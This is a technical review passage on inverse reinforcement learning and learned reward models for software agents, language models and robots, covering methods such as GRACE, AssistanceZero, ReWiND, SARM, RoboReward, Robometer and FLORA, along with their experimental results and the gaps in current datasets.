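A software agent avoids much of what slows IRL down on a robot, such as worn grippers and spills. The agent gets a written instruction, observes the screen of a phone, browser or computer, and taps, clicks or types until it declares the task finished. Researchers usually model this as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent sees the screen but not everything behind it, such as other files or a shop's stock. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that span several applications, the agent receives a reward for achieving the objective or for correctly predicting that an infeasible task will fail.

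For software agents, the counterparts of a robot simulator are scripted users, sandboxed copies of websites, and emulators, which run a phone's operating system on another computer. An emulated phone runs much the same software as a real one, so the reality gap is narrower than for a robot gripper touching a bag of rice. The bigger differences between simulation and real use come from live accounts and real people. On a live account, an agent can email the wrong person or buy a nonrefundable plane ticket, and nobody can undo that with a reset. A scripted user typically wants the same thing from start to finish, while a real person who asked for a cheap flight on Friday may see the prices and decide to leave on Saturday.

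Many of these agents learn from rewards that a task's designer specified. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), designers are moving from hand-written rules about the format of the agent's output towards evidence from the environment, such as a new web address, a completed form or a changed database entry. Because rewards for the outcome arrive only at the end of a session, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, divide a session into subgoals and score both the individual actions and the groups they belong to. This gives the agent better information about which steps helped, but not about the user's preferences.

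### GRACE: a reward written as a program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, infer the reward from demonstrations and write it as a short Python program. The program takes a state, such as a text description of everything on a phone screen, and returns a number. A language model writes the programs, and an evolutionary search keeps those that best separate the demonstrations from other recordings:

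1. Show the language model some demonstrations and have it write a first set of programs.
2. Pick a program, favouring those with high fitness. Show the model its code, some states it scored badly and the scores it gave them, and ask for a better version.
3. Keep the 20 best programs, old or new, and return to step 2, for up to 100 generations.
4. If necessary, train an agent on the best program, add the agent's attempts to the negative examples, and search again.

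The fitness of a program r is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)), and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of the action taken. This is the measure that AIRL uses for its discriminator. AIRL improves a neural network by many small changes to its weights, but a program has no weights to adjust, so GRACE rewrites the code instead.

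Sapora and colleagues at Apple tested the method on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". A bot that solves the levels perfectly provided the demonstrations, and an agent acting at random provided the negative examples. With eight demonstrations per level, the programs reached 100% accuracy on recordings not used in the search.

They then trained agents on these rewards for ten million steps and measured how often the agents completed each level. For comparison, they trained some agents on BabyAI's true reward and others with GAIL, an adversarial imitation method given 2,000 demonstrations per level. The figures are success rates in percent.

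| Level | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| Open two doors in order | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| Open a door described by its location | 39 | 100 | 40 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79 | 35 | 20 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Sort two balls into two rooms (new) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95 | 92 | 31 |

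Agents trained on GRACE's reward sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because GRACE's programs gave partial credit for getting closer to the goal, while BabyAI rewards only success. The three new levels are a harder test, which Sapora and colleagues designed because the language model might have seen the public levels in its training data. The methods differed clearly only on the matching-door level, where the agent trained on GRACE's reward succeeded less than half as often as the one trained on the true reward. GRACE's program for that level had a perfect score on the recorded-data test, but that test only required telling a bot's solutions from random wandering. Guiding a learner is harder because the learner reaches states that neither the bot nor the random agent produced.

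GAIL also had a disadvantage unrelated to the number of demonstrations, because its reward network took images as input, while GRACE's programs read a grid that listed the type and colour of every object.

The phone experiment used 28 recordings of people from a public dataset: 12 of setting a timer, eight of pausing a stopwatch and eight of running one. Sapora and colleagues kept a fifth of them for testing, only five or six recordings. Accuracy again reached 100%, but the negative examples came from other apps, such as the calendar and the calculator. A program could have identified most of these by checking whether the Clock app was open.

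An agent built on a small vision-language model then practised three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated Android phone. Sapora and colleagues report its success as a single training curve averaged over the three tasks, so a failure on one of them might not show.

The timer program is more informative, because anyone can read it. It gives 0.2 points for opening the Timer tab and 100 for entering the right digits, even if the timer never starts. That may be correct for the benchmark task, ClockTimerEntry, but a person who asks for a timer needs it to run. The program also finds the requested time by looking for digits in the instruction. "Set a timer for half an hour" contains none, so the program defaults to 60 seconds and would give the full reward to an agent that entered one minute, an error that could go unnoticed in a neural network.

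Rewards written as code work less well when the state is an image or a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid, agents trained with GRACE scored about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with about 6,500 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting the reward code call image classifiers and other trained networks.

### Text as a sequence of actions

The language model inside such an agent can also be the learner in IRL. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of one, as the action. Adding the token to the text gives the next state, so the action "is" always turns "The color of the sky" into "The color of the sky is". The transition model, which a robot has to learn or approximate, is therefore known exactly, and only the reward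 is missing.

A language model can generate thousands of answers in the time a robot arm takes to make a few attempts. This advantage shrinks when the text is a command to click on something, because what appears next depends on the website.

Practising matters because a cloned policy's errors accumulate. Sun and van der Schaar cite a result by Ross and colleagues (2011) that if a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε. If the expert also provides the right actions for states the learner reaches on its own, the number grows only with Tε. For a 50-step session with a 1% error rate, these terms are 25 and 0.5.

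Developers usually get the missing reward from comparisons, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, and training fits a reward to their choices with the Boltzmann model for comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL. Choosing an answer takes less effort than writing an ideal one, but comparisons work less well for agents that act in the world. A user can compare two drafts of an email, but the agent can't send both to see which gets the better result. Few people would want to watch two 50-step sessions to decide which was better.

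Demonstrations are the alternative. Standard fine-tuning on expert answers is behaviour cloning. An adversarial method instead rewards an answer y to a prompt x according to D(y | x), the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert wrote it:

r(y | x) = log D(y | x) − log(1 − D(y | x))

An answer that the discriminator rates at 90% gets a reward of 2.2, and one rated at 50% gets 0. When demonstrations vary, cloning spreads the model's answers over everything the experts did, while the adversarial objective tends to concentrate on part of it. If half the experts book the cheapest flight and half book the most direct one, cloning produces a mixture and adversarial training may favour one group, so neither result suits every user.

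### Rewards from worked solutions

Researchers had adapted adversarial learning to small language models by 2018, according to *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026). More recent work applies it to models that reason step by step before answering.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to score the reasoning in a solution. A critic that only has to distinguish the expert's text from the model's may learn to recognise writing style. They therefore counted a model's solution as a good example if its final answer matched the expert's, and as a bad one if it didn't. They also inserted errors into expert solutions to make more bad examples.

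On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems with human-written solutions, one seven-billion-parameter model answered 85.8% correctly after training on this reward, compared with 70.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Across three datasets and three models, training on the learned reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases, although that count uses the best of three versions of the reward in each case.

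The versions differed in how often the critic gave a score. A single score at the end produced the 85.8% result, compared with 78.8% for a score every 15 tokens and 38.4% for a score for every token. The most detailed feedback was the hardest to learn from in this comparison, even though detailed feedback would be most useful in long sessions on a phone or computer. Using the critic to pick the best of 16 attempts also raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, without any further training of the model.

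Fanconi and colleagues say the method needs no external checker, but comparing final answers with the expert's serves much the same purpose. That comparison is possible in arithmetic, where each problem has one right answer, but two people can book different flights from the same instruction and both be right.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains the model together with an adversarial critic instead of checking answers, and both reason in words before giving their output. The method could extend to tasks without a single right answer, but it still teaches the model to act like the experts in the dataset, who may not want what a particular user wants.

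### Recovering the reward a model was trained on

Researchers can also apply IRL to a trained language model, treating its answers as demonstrations to infer what its training rewarded. They can then compare the inferred reward with the known one, which is rarely possible with people.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language and then inferred a reward from their outputs. The inferred reward predicted human judgements of toxicity with up to 85% accuracy. But the learner received pairs of answers already sorted by toxicity, with a non-toxic answer from the trained model as the better example and a toxic answer from the original model as the worse one, so it didn't have to discover that toxicity was the difference.

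Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR^3*, avoid this sorting. Their network sees one answer from the trained model and several from the original model to the same prompt, and learns to pick out the trained model's answer. Apart from its scale, the reward it learns is approximately

R(x, y) = log [P_trained(y | x) / P_original(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Suppose training raised the probability of one answer from 5% to 20% and left another at 10%. The first answer then gets a reward log 4 ≈ 1.4 higher than the second. In tests, the reconstructed rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on the reconstructed rewards won about half of their comparisons with the models under study, as expected if the rewards are equivalent in practice.

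These conditions are close to ideal for IRL. RLHF pushes a model towards the same Boltzmann formula that the method assumes, and researchers can sample as many answers as they like. People provide far fewer demonstrations and follow the formula less closely. The reconstruction covers only what training changed, so a preference that the original model had and training left alone doesn't appear in the ratio.

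Even here, many rewards fit the behaviour. Beigi and colleagues look only for a reward that explains the change well enough to reveal shortcuts, such as a reward for long answers. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian IRL to show where the evidence is too weak to trust. *Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the possibilities by focusing on pairs of answers that the current reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence.

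### Helping before the goal is known

In an *assistance game*, an agent works with a person and infers the goal while they work. Both receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the agent's action and θ, a description of the goal that only the person knows at first. Two earlier papers introduced the idea in 2014 and 2016, the second under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

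The shared reward gives the agent a reason to ask questions. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the user wants the cheapest flight and 40% sure that they want the direct one. For the user, the time and annoyance of answering a question are equivalent to losing 5 euros, and a wrong ticket without a refund costs 100 euros. Booking the cheapest flight without asking has an expected loss of 40 euros, so the agent should ask. If the user can change the ticket for 10 euros, the expected loss is 4 euros, so the agent should book without asking.

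Earlier experiments, including CLIPS, involved only a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. Only the person sees a blueprint of the house. Each of the 1,100 positions in the building area can hold one of ten block types, including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Every correct change earns a point, and every wrong one loses a point.

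An assistant trained with a standard RL algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Even after considerable tuning, it built only 7% of the house, while one trained with AssistanceZero built 27%.

AssistanceZero separates inferring the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A tree search, similar to the one in AlphaZero, uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The network trains on simulated games with known blueprints, which provide the correct answers, as in the supervised reward inference of Schwarzer and colleagues.

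The simulated games need a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and measured how well each model predicted their actions. These are four of the models:

| Model of the person | Prediction error when building alone (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| RL with some randomness, close to the Boltzmann model | 12.23 | 99% |
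| AlphaZero, trained to build well | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning from the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model closest to the Boltzmann assumption predicted people worst, and it built much faster than people did. Assistants trained with either of the first two models were the least helpful across the simulated partners. The cloned model predicted individual actions well, but its errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Adding planning fixed most of these problems, so Laidlaw and colleagues used the combined model to train the assistant for their trial with people.

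Sixteen participants each built a different house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how AssistanceZero handled corrections, as it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after a person had removed one or two.

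This is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal while it helps a real person, but the setting made the task easier. A wrong block took only one action to remove, and the goal never changed. The participants were copying a blueprint, so the assistant never had to help someone who was still deciding what to build.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could train language models. The actions would be messages, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the task was complete. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass. Such an assistant would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but its training would again depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

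### What a record of clicks leaves out

A log of clicks shows what somebody chose but rarely why. A user who books the third flight on a list may have wanted that airline, a short journey or an afternoon departure. The log can include everything that was on the screen, so it gives a fuller record of the person's options than is available in robotics, though it doesn't show which of them the person read.

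Software can misjudge a user's preferences from a booking if it counts flights the user never saw as options, as with the chair that blocked the straight path. A user who cares a great deal about price may still book a more expensive flight because they never opened the page with the cheapest one.

Such logs are difficult to collect because a few hours of someone's phone use can reveal their messages, bank balance and medical appointments. *Video2GUI* (2026) avoids private logs by extracting instructions and actions from tutorial videos. It selects suitable videos, converts them into sequences of steps, and works out where on the screen each action took place. This could provide many demonstrations of how to use software, but someone demonstrating a booking site doesn't have to take the flight, so their choice of departure time is weak evidence of what travellers want.

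Pooling data from many users creates another problem, because people mean different things by the same words. If 70% of those who ask for "a cheap flight" would accept a long stopover and 30% wouldn't, an agent with one reward for everybody will disappoint one of the groups, however much data it has. It could help to combine the instruction with the user's past choices by Bayes' rule, as on a robot, but a new user has no past choices.

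Automatic checkers won't detect this disappointment. A checker that looks for a ticket to Lisbon dated Friday accepts both a direct flight and one with a nine-hour stopover. Only the person taking the flight can judge whether it was a good choice. Neither GRACE nor the Minecraft trial tested that kind of judgement, because GRACE's phone tasks came from a dataset and the Minecraft players had a blueprint to copy.

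## Do reward models trained on large datasets do the job instead?

The IRL methods tested on robot arms learn a reward for one task at a time. MPAIL2, for example, needed 10 to 15 demonstrations for each task. Developers train a *progress reward model* only once, on videos of many tasks. Given an instruction and camera images, it estimates how far the robot has progressed through the task, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimates are accurate on new tasks, a person could get a reward for a new task by typing an instruction instead of recording demonstrations.

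### From the order of frames to a reward

A video of somebody doing a task contains no rewards, but later frames usually show the task closer to completion. XIRL (2021) used this to learn from videos of different bodies, such as a human hand and a robot gripper, doing the same task. It trained a network to map frames from the same stage of the task to nearby points, and rewarded an agent for approaching the point for the finished task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, reports that Rank2Reward (2024) learns its reward from rankings of passive videos.

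A network can be trained on the order of frames with the Boltzmann model for comparisons, treating the later frame as the preferred one. But the frames are ordered by time, and nobody has judged the later one to be better.

Many newer models predict elapsed time directly. Frame t of a video with T frames gets the label t/T, which misrepresents progress when people pause. Suppose carrying a mug takes ten seconds, but a demonstrator stops four seconds in to answer a question and resumes ten seconds later. During the stop, the label rises from 0.2 to 0.7 while the mug stays where it is.

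### ReWiND

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) designed a progress reward model for labs that can record only a few demonstrations. For their simulated tests, they used five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data. They used a language model to write five to ten extra versions of each instruction in the smaller set.

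These demonstrations are meant to show success. A network trained only on successes may learn that progress always rises, and it would then reward a robot that drops the cup. ReWiND's training has three features that work against this:

- *Rewinding.* The software plays a video up to some frame i and then runs the last k frames backwards, with labels that fall from i/T to (i − k)/T. A video of a gripper picking up a cup then looks like one of a gripper dropping it.
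- *Wrong instructions.* The software pairs some videos with an instruction for a different task and labels every frame 0.
- *No frame numbers.* The network knows which frame came first but not the position of the others, because it could otherwise estimate progress by counting.

In simulation, a robot with this reward practised eight new tasks for 100,000 steps each. Its average success rate, excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 79%, about twice the rate with the next-best reward model. With a reward for success alone, the rate stayed near zero.

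The real-robot test used a pair of inexpensive Koch arms on five tasks. An hour of practice raised the average success rate from 12% to 68%, while with the best competing model from the simulations the rate rose from 8% to 10%. Two of the tasks, separating cups and folding a towel, resembled the training tasks. The others added clutter, a new arrangement of objects or an unfamiliar phrase ("the fruit-colored object").

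The robot needed no new demonstrations, but a person still had to put the objects back and tell the software when an attempt had succeeded. Success ended the attempt and added a bonus to the reward. The bonus matters because ReWiND's reward at each step is the progress score itself, not the increase in it. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the mug just above the plate at a progress of 0.9 for 50 more steps adds about 36 to the discounted total reward. If the bonus is smaller than that, the robot gets more reward by hovering for those steps than by finishing.

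ReWiND also has trouble with scenes unlike its training data. When the two arms passed a sponge between them and scrubbed a plate, its scores tracked the successful demonstration poorly. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the sponge was partly hidden from the camera and the Open X-Embodiment data contained no two-armed robots. The reward also didn't help when the starting policy confidently did the wrong task.

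### Stages instead of seconds

Elapsed time is an especially poor label for folding a T-shirt, because flattening a crumpled shirt can take a few movements or dozens. In Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, a fully flattened shirt could get a time label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Their remedy was to have annotators mark where each stage of the task begins and ends. A frame in stage k then gets the label

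y = P + αₖ × (share of stage k completed)

where αₖ is the average share of the total time that stage k takes across all recordings, and P is the sum of those shares for the earlier stages. If flattening takes half the time on average and folding takes 40%, a flattened shirt always gets 0.5 and a half-folded one 0.7, however long the demonstrator took. One network predicts the stage, and a second predicts progress within it.

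Chen and colleagues trained SARM on about 700 annotated recordings, keeping a tenth of them for testing. It then classified 36 attempts by a real robot as successes, partial successes or failures, and got 35 right. ReWiND's method, trained on the same recordings, got 27 right.

To improve imitation, they then fine-tuned π0, an openly released vision-language-action model, on 200 hours of shirt folding, giving more weight to moments after which SARM's progress score rose. These are the numbers of successes in 12 attempts.

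| Training of the policy | Fold a flattened shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all 200 hours | 1 | 0 |
| Cloning, only the 20 hours of quick demonstrations | 7 | 0 |
| Cloning weighted by ReWiND's scores | 6 | 3 |
| Cloning weighted by SARM's scores | 10 | 8 |

All four policies moved the shirt from a box to the middle of the table in every attempt, so imitation alone was enough for the easy part. On the crumpled shirt, the gap between SARM and plain cloning is too large to be luck, but the gap between SARM and ReWiND could be luck. SARM's reward only selected which human movements the real robot copied, and the robot did not learn from it by trial and error. A flaw in the reward could therefore do less damage than in RL, where the robot searches for behaviour that scores well.

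### RoboReward

The models above were trained for particular robots or tasks. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) aimed to train one that would work across many robots and tasks. Their model gives each complete attempt a single score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

They created examples of failure by changing the instructions paired with successful videos and by cutting videos short. For example, a successful video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "clean the pot", and a partial success if it is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf. They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 scored examples. Training the smaller model without the artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

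Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 human-checked examples. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. GPT-5 was off by 0.81, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, by 0.91. The comparison dates from January 2026, so it excludes general models released since. Accuracy varied a lot by robot and scene, and RoboReward's error was 1.39 on one two-armed robot.

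They then used the scores as rewards for RL on a real WidowX arm. For comparison, a person watched each attempt and reported only whether it had succeeded. The figures are success rates in percent over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No RL, starting policy only | 5 | 10 |
| Person reporting success | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50 | 80 |
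| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

RoboReward did worse than the person on both tasks, but with 20 trials each, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Its advantage over Gemini is much clearer.

### Robometer

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 types of robot. Many of these show failed attempts, which earlier models mostly left out because it is hard to label how far a failed attempt got at each moment. Robometer learns from failures without those labels by comparing whole attempts. During training, the model is given two videos and one instruction, and learns to pick the better video and to estimate progress and success in the first.

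On 976 new trajectories from three universities, Robometer ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. ReWiND's small network scored 0.01, even after training on the same million trajectories, so the method needs a large pre-trained model at this scale. *TOPReward* (2026) does no training on robot data. It asks a vision-language model whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. It scored 0.13 in Liang and colleagues' comparison.

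In a real-robot test, Liang and colleagues trained π0 with RL for up to 45 minutes. Success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's reward and to 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. They also used Robometer to determine when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to reset the scene.

RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. In another example, when a robot dropped a marker on the way to a pen holder, Robometer's progress estimate fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high. These results come from a competing team that tested the smaller RoboReward model and used its scores during attempts, although Lee and colleagues had designed it to score an attempt at the end.

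*ProcVLM* (2026), published two months after Robometer, introduces a competing model and compares it with Robometer on clips that typically last about a second. Robometer normally receives the first frame of an attempt along with the current one, so short clips put it at a disadvantage.

Some errors affect most of these models. A robot that has to move several objects looks much the same when it picks up the first and the second, and a model with a short memory can't track how many the robot has moved. Large models may also take too long to score every step. Zhang and colleagues add in their survey that images don't always show an unstable grasp or the first moments of a failed contact, which force or touch sensors might detect.

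### Reward code from five demonstrations

A language model can also write the reward as a program. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes Text2Reward and Language to Rewards, which turn a description of a task into code, and Eureka, which revises the code based on how well a policy trained with it performs. These programs need numbers, such as the exact position of a lid, that are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

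Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, get these numbers from a camera. Their system, FLORA, learns a reward from five demonstrations:

1. Someone marks the relevant objects in one image, such as the gripper, the peg and the hole, or a detector finds them. Software then tracks points on these objects in three dimensions and records their positions relative to each other.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model, divides the task into stages and writes several candidate programs. Each turns the tracked points into a progress score φ.
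3. A numerical search fits the constants in each program, such as how close counts as touching, to three of the demonstrations.
4. The language model sees how the best programs did on all five demonstrations and writes better ones. Steps 3 and 4 repeat for one to eight hours.

GRACE searches for reward programs for software agents in a similar way. But FLORA doesn't use its program directly as the reward. It adds the program's score to a success signal R, which is 1 if the task has succeeded and 0 otherwise:

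R′ = R + [γφ(s′) − φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)]

The first bracket is potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Under shaping alone, a robot that lifts a peg to a progress of 0.8 and then drops it loses the reward it gained, so the attempt scores about the same as one in which the robot never moved. FLORA's second bracket addresses this with Ψ(m), where m is the highest milestone reached so far. Ψ(m) grows with each new milestone and never falls. Xu and colleagues prove that the best policy still doesn't change. For attempts that end, the proof also requires the software to handle the final potential correctly, as ordinary shaping does.

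Tests on a real Franka arm compared FLORA with a version of ReWiND trained on the same demonstrations plus Open X-Embodiment data, and with a reward from a success classifier alone. All three methods started with the same 5 demonstrations for the policy, or 20 for the light bulb task. The figures are successes out of 20 attempts.

| Task | Practice | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
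| Open a hinged box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg in a tight hole | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Insert a peg in a tight hole | 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a light bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

ReWiND also reached 20 out of 20 on the box and the peg after 40 minutes, so FLORA's advantage on those two tasks was speed. Only FLORA had any success with the bulb.

Xu and colleagues then kept the box-opening reward and changed the scene. After 30 minutes of new practice, the robot opened two unfamiliar boxes in 18 and 17 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 15 attempts with the camera moved by about 45 degrees, and in 19 with the box moved by 10 centimetres in each direction. ReWiND's reward led to at most two successes in any of these tests. The learned reward could therefore be reused, whereas guided cost learning had not produced a reusable one when the cup moved. But the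 robot had to practise again each time, and the new boxes had the same kind of hinge.

FLORA still needs a success signal for every attempt. It also assumes progress never has to go backwards. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it out a little and try again, and the shaping term penalises the retreat. The robot recovers the lost reward when the peg goes in, but an inexperienced learner may never get that far.

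Xu and colleagues overstate the difference between the methods when they describe SARM as requiring over 200 hours of demonstrations. Those hours trained SARM's folding policy, while its reward model used the 700 annotated recordings.

### Scores that rise with time

Researchers often test progress models by checking whether the scores rise steadily during a video of a successful attempt. Three of the papers also test whether the model ranks good attempts above bad ones, which is harder. Changing one part of a model can affect the two results very differently.

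| Model | Rises with time in successful videos | Ranks attempts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, with numbered frames | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Robometer, trained only on progress | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| FLORA, with a neural network instead of code | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| FLORA | 0.97 | 0.80 |

All the figures are correlations, but the papers used different tests, so only rows for the same system are comparable. A model that only tracked elapsed time would score 1 in the first column. The second column matters more for RL, because a robot that is still learning makes mostly bad attempts. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), a benchmark published in October, focuses on attempts that go wrong and then recover.

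### Success signals and human help

A robot can also learn without a progress model if it receives a signal when it succeeds. Jianlan Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Science Robotics*, trained a classifier to recognise success from camera images and let a person take control during an attempt. The robot learned from these interventions as well as from its own trials. Kun Lei and colleagues (2026), in the same journal, started with a policy cloned from human demonstrations and improved it by RL on the robot.

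The best results in RoboReward's comparison came from a person who reported only success or failure. In FLORA's experiment, the same kind of signal did much worse, with no successes on two of the three tasks after an hour. The starting policies probably explain part of the difference, because a success signal gives no guidance until the robot succeeds by chance. RoboReward's WidowX arm began with a policy that had been trained on a large dataset and already succeeded occasionally, while FLORA's Franka arm had only a few demonstrations to start from.

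Interventions reduce that problem and also give evidence of what the person wants. Someone who takes over as the mug nears the laptop probably wants the mug kept away from the laptop. But if the classifier checks only whether the mug has reached the plate, the reward doesn't include this preference. The robot may avoid the laptop at first because it has copied the intervention, then return to the shorter path, which also counts as success.

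Large imitation-trained policies such as π0 need no reward and can do many tasks straight away. They handled the easy shirt task without help but started at 20% in both of Robometer's RL tasks. In these experiments, reward models were most useful when added to imitation, either to select the data or to guide practice afterwards.

### Is this inverse reinforcement learning at scale?

Progress reward models fit the broad definition of IRL, since they infer a reward from recordings of human behaviour. They also reduce some of the ambiguity that hampers learning from a few demonstrations. A network trained on a million recordings from different rooms can learn that lamps are irrelevant to putting a mug on a plate. The model also takes an instruction, so a user could in principle add "without going over the laptop".

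But most of these models learn from labels that contain little information about how a person wants something done. Suppose some people in the dataset carry the mug straight over the laptop and others go round it. The labels for both kinds of video start near 0 and end at 1, so a model that fits them perfectly treats both as complete successes. RoboReward's scale has the same gap because it defines all five scores by the final state, so a mug carried over the keyboard still gets a 5 if it arrives safely.

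Robometer learns from comparisons, but software labels them using rules: an expert's attempt ranks above a failed one, the right task above the wrong one, and a forward video above a rewound one. No person chose which of two successful attempts they preferred. The comparisons train a separate output of the network, so they affect the progress score only through the parts that the two outputs share.

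The experiments can't settle whether such models could learn an individual's wishes. In the real-robot tests of ReWiND, SARM, RoboReward, Robometer and FLORA, success meant completing a task, and no participant brought a preference of their own for the robot to infer. The results are good evidence that a general model can recognise a finished task, including on some robots and in some rooms it hasn't seen. Masked IRL and FLEX tested different preferences about how to move, but these were assigned, and the sets of tasks were much smaller.

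FLORA uses potential shaping, so a preference expressed only in φ can't change which policy is best. Suppose all five demonstrations go round the laptop, and the program gives those paths a higher φ. The robot may learn that route first, but the best policy still depends only on R. With a discount factor of 0.99, success is worth 0.67 after 40 steps straight across the laptop and 0.55 after 60 steps round it, so the best policy goes straight across.

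Changing R itself would fix this. If the straight path spends ten steps above the laptop, a penalty of about 0.015 for each of those steps is enough to make the detour better. A general model could recognise the laptop and the finished task, but the size of the penalty depends on the person, and IRL tries to infer it from a detour, a push or a remark. Some work already combines general models with IRL. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, ELEMENTAL has a vision-language model write the features and uses IRL to construct the reward from them.

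## What data and tests would show that it works in the real world?

A progress reward model can learn what a finished task looks like from a million recordings. To learn how large a detour a particular person would accept to protect a laptop, researchers need recordings of people with different preferences doing the same task. They also need a test that goes beyond checking whether the inferred reward fits the behaviour it was inferred from.

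### What robot datasets contain

Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories and types of robot. DROID, another large public collection, uses one standard setup. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this setup as a seven-jointed Franka arm with a two-finger gripper, on a mobile table, with one stereo camera on the wrist and at least one more nearby. Developers use both collections mainly to train policies, and a typical recording consists of camera images, the arm's movements and an instruction.

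This format leaves out failures and the stages of a task, which RoboReward and SARM had to add. Other gaps are harder to fill afterwards. If one operator carries the mug round the laptop and another carries it straight over, the recordings don't show whether the two wanted different things, had different skill with the controls, or worked at different desks. An instruction such as "put the mug on the plate" doesn't explain the detour. A clean demonstration also never shows somebody stopping the robot to correct it.

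Recording in homes also requires consent. A camera in a kitchen can capture children, visitors, medicines and letters on the table. The person who agreed to the recording can't consent for a visitor, and an open licence on the dataset doesn't show that anyone asked for consent.

RoboArena's data fill some of these gaps. Evaluators watch two robot policies attempt the same task, give each a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred, and explain why in writing. The recordings include failures. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators regularly had a clear preference even when they gave both attempts the same progress score, for example because one robot moved more swiftly or confidently. But the evaluators were testing policies for academic laboratories, not getting their own chores done, and nobody recorded what they wanted before they saw the attempts.

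### Two records for each person

A more useful dataset would record what each person wants separately from what they do. If researchers infer a preference from a person's detour and then test it on more of that person's detours, they can mistake a habit or the effect of an awkward joystick for a preference.

| What to record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Written wishes and rankings of filmed motions, before the person touches the robot | Whether the inferred reward matches anything besides the behaviour it came from |
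| How many seconds of delay the person would accept to avoid each kind of harm | How large a penalty should be |
| Demonstrations with the objects moved, and with a second gripper | Whether the person is avoiding the laptop or the lamp, and which rewards fit only one machine |
| What the person could reach, see and do with the controls | Whether they could not do something or did not want to |
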